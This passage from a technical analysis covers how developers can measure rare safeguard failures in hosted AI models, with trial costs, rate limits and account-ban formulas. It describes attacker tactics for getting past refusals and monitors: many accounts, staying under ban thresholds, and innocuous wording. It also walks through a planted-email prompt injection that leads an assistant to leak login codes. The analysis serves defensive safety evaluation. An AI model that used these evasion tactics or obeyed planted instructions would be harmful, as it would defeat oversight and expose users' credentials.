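| Tools | More tools or wider permissions give an agent more ways to do harm | Compare the tools and permissions with the live settings, then replay recorded sessions and compare the agent's calls |
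| Filters | The test may include a filter that some users do not have | Send requests that should trigger the filter through both systems and compare what gets through |
| Sampling settings | Greedy decoding can hide failures that occur in sampled answers | Record the temperature, token limits and reasoning effort, then compare refusal rates on borderline requests |
| Silent updates | The provider may change the model without changing its name | Send a fixed set of borderline requests every day and compare refusal rates |

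Outside evaluators cannot easily rule out silent model updates. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that providers disclose little about how often they update their models.

The daily check works best with requests that the model refuses about half the time. With 1,000 answers a day, a tester would usually detect a change of about six percentage points from one day to the next. Requests that the model refuses firmly are much less useful, because 1,000 answers would usually contain no failures even if an update had raised the failure rate tenfold, to 0.01%. A change in the borderline refusal rate does not show how the rate of rare failures has changed, so the count of clean trials has to restart, as it does after a patch.

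## Test budgets, rate limits and account bans

The count of clean trials restarts whenever the model changes, so a developer has to pay for the same test again and again. One way to shorten it is to allow fewer attempts. On a hosted service, the number of attempts one attacker can make is

N = accounts × attempts per account per day × days

Suppose an attacker runs ten accounts, the provider allows 50 attempts a day on each, and the model version stays in use for 90 days. The attacker then gets N = 10 × 50 × 90 = 45,000 attempts. The number of clean trials needed is about 298 times N for a 1% risk and 58 times N for a 5% risk.

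| Tolerated risk | Target rate | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 4.5 million | 13.4 million |
| 5% | 1 in 880,000 | 2.6 million |
| 10% | 1 in 430,000 | 1.3 million |

Halving N, the number of attempts the attacker can make, halves the number of trials the test needs. At the 1% level, lowering the limit from 50 attempts a day to 25 cuts the test by 6.7 million trials. Faster detection also lowers N. If the limit stayed at 50 but the provider found and closed all ten accounts within a week, and the attacker could not replace them, N would be 3,500 and the test would need about a million trials.

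A provider that wants a low N has to limit attempts at harmful requests specifically, which requires a separate count of refused or flagged requests. A cap of 50 messages a day on everything would interfere with ordinary work, and general limits are usually looser for bigger customers. Anthropic's *Pricing* describes three usage tiers with rising limits, and customers can negotiate higher ones.

### What the trials cost

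Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and half that for batches of requests that can wait. At batch prices, a chat trial with 500 tokens of input and a 300-token answer costs $0.008.

Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour agent coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The session costs $0.58 with Claude Opus 5.5, including $0.08 for running time, and would cost $1.08 with Fable 5.2. The batch discount does not apply to agent sessions that Anthropic hosts.

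Grading adds to the cost of both. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, could read each transcript for a fraction of a cent. Suppose it flags 1% of trials and a person reviews each flagged trial, at $1 per chat answer and $10 per agent session.

| | Chat answer | One-hour agent session |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | $0.008 | $1.08 |
| Automatic grader | $0.0001 | $0.003 |
| Human review of flags | $0.01 | $0.10 |
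| **Total per trial** | **$0.018** | **$1.18** |
| 29,808 trials (the email assistant's target) | $540 | $35,000 |
| 2.6 million trials | $48,000 | $3.1 million |
| 13.4 million trials | $243,000 | $15.9 million |

In the chat test, human review costs more than the model. If the grader flagged 0.1% of answers for review instead of 1%, the cost of 13.4 million trials would halve to about $122,000. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost would instead rise to about $780,000.

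Prices at other companies are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50 per million tokens, also with half off for batches. A long system prompt can add little to the bill, because the service can store and reuse it. Fable 5.2 reads stored text for $0.20 per million tokens, so a 10,000-token system prompt adds 0.2 cents to a trial instead of 8. A developer testing its own model pays for computing rather than list prices, and presumably spends less.

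Feng and colleagues call direct tests with many attempts per request "often prohibitively expensive", but they collected at least 9.5 million answers from two inexpensive models for their own reference data. A large developer could therefore run a chat test with 13.4 million trials. The agent version is much harder, because of the time it takes as well as the cost. With 10,000 sessions running at once, it would take 56 days.

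### How bans reduce the number of attempts

Let d be the probability that a refused attempt leads to a ban before the attacker can try again. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- success, with probability p
- a refusal and a ban, with probability d(1 − p)
- a refusal without a ban, with probability (1 − d)(1 − p)

After a refusal without a ban, the attacker is back at the starting point. Only the other two outcomes end the series, so the chance that it ends in success is

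p / (p + d(1 − p))

If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and a probability d of getting the account banned, an account's chance of succeeding before a ban is about p/d when p is much smaller than d. With p = 0.01% and d = 5%, that chance is 0.2%. An attacker with 1,000 accounts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.002)^1,000, or about 86%, of succeeding at least once.

An account lasts 1/d attempts on average, or 20 in this example. Bans therefore replace the earlier formula for N with a simpler one:

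N ≈ accounts / d

For the attacker with ten accounts, N falls from 45,000 to about 200. Showing that the risk is at most 1% then takes about 59,600 clean trials instead of 13.4 million. Running those trials as agent sessions costs about $71,000 instead of $15.9 million.

A tester needs far fewer attempts to measure d than p because bans are common. If 50 of 1,000 refused attempts led to bans, the 95% lower bound on d would be about 3.9%, and using that bound instead of the observed 5% would raise N by less than a third. However, three things can make the true N larger than the estimate from such a test.

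Bans may come late. If the provider reviews accounts once a day and the attacker can make 50 more attempts before the review, an account lasts about 70 attempts instead of 20.

The attempts most likely to succeed may also be the least likely to cause a ban, because a request that looks harmless can get past both the model and the monitor. If new wording raised p to 0.1% and lowered d to 1%, the chance of success per account would rise from 0.2% to 9%. An attacker with ten accounts would then have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester therefore has to measure d on the kinds of request that come closest to working.

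d usually varies from one refusal to the next. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations before it acts against an account, so the first few refusals probably carry little risk of a ban. An attacker who uses each account for only a few attempts could therefore avoid most bans.

### Why the number of accounts matters most

If each refusal carries a 5% chance of a ban (d = 5%), about 92% of accounts would be banned after 50 refusals. Cutting the daily limit from 50 to 25 attempts would therefore slow the attacker down but leave the total number of attempts, N, almost unchanged. A per-account limit lowers N meaningfully only if it caps an account's lifetime attempts below about 1/d, which is 20 here. Doubling the number of accounts doubles N.

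Attackers can obtain accounts in large numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million answers from Claude as training material. They bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The largest campaign collected more than 13 million answers, although Anthropic detected it while it was still running.

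Each account averaged about 670 exchanges. Even if Anthropic eventually banned every account, the rate was at most one ban per 670 exchanges, or 0.15%. Most of those requests looked like normal work, so a series of plainly harmful requests would probably attract bans much sooner. But the case shows that a well-funded attacker can have far more than the ten accounts assumed. With 20,000 accounts and d at 5%, N is 400,000, and showing that the risk is at most 1% takes about 119 million clean trials.

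Linking accounts is the most direct response. If the provider can sort an attacker's 1,000 accounts into 20 groups and close a whole group when it bans one account, the attacker has 20 chances instead of 1,000, and the probability of success falls from 86% to about 4%. Anthropic linked the fraudulent accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, request data and coordinated timing. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of a company post.

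Identity checks work by making each new account slower to get. At a 0.2% chance of success per account, an attacker goes through about 500 accounts per success. At one minute per account, that takes about eight hours. If an identity check raises the time to two hours per account, it takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Anthropic began asking some users for identification in 2026. On its help page, preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, Anthropic says the checks help prevent abuse and apply to "a few use cases". A reseller that has already passed the checks can undo much of the benefit.

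### Turning bans into time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a full argument that a hosted model is safe enough to release. Its hypothetical attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and it measures the attacker's effort in hours rather than attempts.

One method is to test account bans separately from refusals. In the main test, expert testers try to get harmful answers without losing their accounts. Each time the provider would have banned a tester, a fixed number of hours is added to the tester's total time. A second team sets that number by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and specialists adjust it for illegal methods the team cannot try. The results form a curve relating hours spent to harmful requests answered, which the developer compares with estimates of how much time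 would-be attackers are willing to spend.

Counting hours can account for attackers who learn from each refusal, for whom the formula with a constant p does not hold. But the final risk figure depends on expert guesses about motives and damage, and Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

The argument also requires the developer to react quickly. In one simulation, a method that defeats all the safeguards appears after release, and the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within a month would be in time. The argument works for harms that take an attacker weeks of questions. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to make when a few answers are enough, since the damage might come before any ban or fix.

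AISI describes using continuous testing or a bounty for reported attacks to track risk after release, which a single clean run before release cannot do.

### Effort in published safety tests

Developers' public standards tend to describe persistence without giving a value for N. Anthropic's 2025 standard for models that might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons requires the models to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" them. OpenAI says its layers of protection for Astra include refusals, automatic classifiers, later detection and the disruption of attackers.

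Government testers often report how long an attack took to develop. According to the US think tank CNAS (2026), AISI needed six hours in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many harmful requests. For Claude Fable 5, AISI developed an attack on single questions within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. At one attempt a minute, six hours would be 360 attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of getting the account banned (d = 5%), that would use up about 18 accounts, which a determined attacker could probably replace.

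Fable 5's system card includes a test with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, according to Digital Applied (2026). Ten accounts would make the same number of attempts on average before all were banned, if each refusal carried a 5% chance of a ban. Without bans, those accounts could make 45,000 attempts in 90 days. Readers therefore need to know the access rules to judge whether 200 attempts is a lot.

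### What bans cost ordinary users

No provider could run a service with a 5% chance of a ban per refusal, because ordinary users sometimes get mistaken refusals. A user who received one a month would have a 46% chance of losing the account within a year.

A threshold works better. If the provider bans an account after ten refused harmful requests in one day, the attacker gets ten attempts per account instead of 20, and a user who gets one mistaken refusal a month is very unlikely to reach ten. But an attacker who knows the rule can stop at nine a day and make 810 attempts per account in 90 days. The provider can counter this by adding a second limit over a longer period, but it must keep records to enforce it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the company keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security,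 Data Retention* notes that one purpose of this retention is to catch abuse spread over several requests. It also reduces privacy for customers with confidential data.

Public figures give some idea of how often bans are wrong. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reversed 2.9% of appealed bans in the first half of 2025 (1,000 of 35,000), 3.3% in the second half, and 10.6% in the first half of 2026 (42,000 of 398,000).

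The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of the bans in that half-year, but only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the rest had been wrongly banned as often as those who appealed, there would have been 1.2 million mistakes in total. The true number is probably much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The figures also cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they do not measure the accuracy of bans for harmful requests.

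A strict filter makes automatic bans riskier for ordinary users. Anthropic set the filters on Fable 5 to block a wider margin of harmless requests than on earlier models, to be more confident that they stop harmful ones. A ban can cut someone off from their work, which is worse than the nuisance of a blocked question. For Fable 5.2, many flagged requests go to a less capable model instead, and cybersecurity and biology researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Sending a request to a weaker model is much gentler than a ban, but it does not reduce N, because the attacker keeps the account and can try again.

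### Where limits do not help

Account bans can't limit attempts on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can make as many attempts as their hardware allows. They can also remove the refusals altogether, as the maker of the "abliterated" Qwen model did. A low failure rate therefore provides little protection against a determined user. Clymer and colleagues' argument covers only hosted models. They mention but do not develop another argument, that open-weight models could offset their own danger by making society more resilient.

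Limits and bans also cannot reduce N below the number of people who try. If 100,000 unconnected users each make one attempt, N is 100,000, but no account comes near a daily limit, and a ban after the attempt comes too late to prevent a success. At a 1% tolerated risk, this case takes about 30 million clean trials. Anyone who finds a working prompt can also publish it, giving everyone else a much higher chance of success.

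Text planted for agents to read is the hardest case, because the attacker needs no account and rate limits or bans would punish only the victims. Each time a victim's agent reads the text, the attacker gets another attempt. If someone sends the same malicious email to 10,000 users of the email assistant, and the assistant leaks a login code 0.01% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one user's code gets out.

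The provider can block the email's text instead of an account. If each refused attempt has a 1% chance of triggering an alert that blocks the email everywhere, the ban formula gives about a 1% chance of a leak before the block. This assumes the block takes effect before the next assistant reads the email, but thousands might read it within minutes. The attacker can also write new emails, and after 100 sufficiently different ones, the chance of a leak is back to 63%. Limits on the agent's tools are more dependable here. If the assistant can't send messages to strangers, the number of malicious emails no longer matters for this kind of leak.

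### Choosing a method by target rate

The right method depends mainly on the target rate. The costs in the table use the same prices as before and assume no failures.

| Target rate | Method | Clean trials at 95% | Cost, chat | Cost, agent sessions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or higher | Direct trials | Up to 2,995 | Up to $54 | Up to $3,500 | Trials are independent and resemble real attempts |
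| 0.1% to 0.001% | Costly direct trials | 2,995 to 299,572 | $54 to $5,400 | $3,500 to $354,000 | As above; the tester also knows how many failures the grader misses, and the model acts the same in tests as in use |
| Below 0.001% | Indirect estimates and limits on attempts | Over 299,572 | Over $5,400 | Over $354,000 | Rare failures follow the pattern of common ones, or the sampling reaches every type of failure; attackers cannot easily replace accounts |

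The assumptions in the middle row matter for short tests too, but they become harder to check as the target falls. The dividing line at 0.001% suits long agent sessions better than chat. Running 100,000 trials, the most Kaur treats as feasible, would cost about $118,000 in agent sessions but only $1,800 in chat answers. A developer could afford to test chat directly at target rates a hundred times lower. At those rates, however, grading errors and the model's ability to recognise tests are likely to cause more doubt than the number of trials.

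In the bottom row, neither method is enough by itself. Indirect estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the forecasts Anthropic tested apply only when attackers do not adapt. Capping attempts can limit the harm from a wrong estimate if the cap leaves a margin. Suppose an indirect method puts the failure rate at one in ten million. A cautious developer might plan for one in a million, which allows about 10,000 attempts at a 1% risk. With a 5% chance of a ban after each refusal, an attacker would need about 500 accounts for that many attempts. The developer then has to show that nobody can easily get 500 accounts, which it can test directly.
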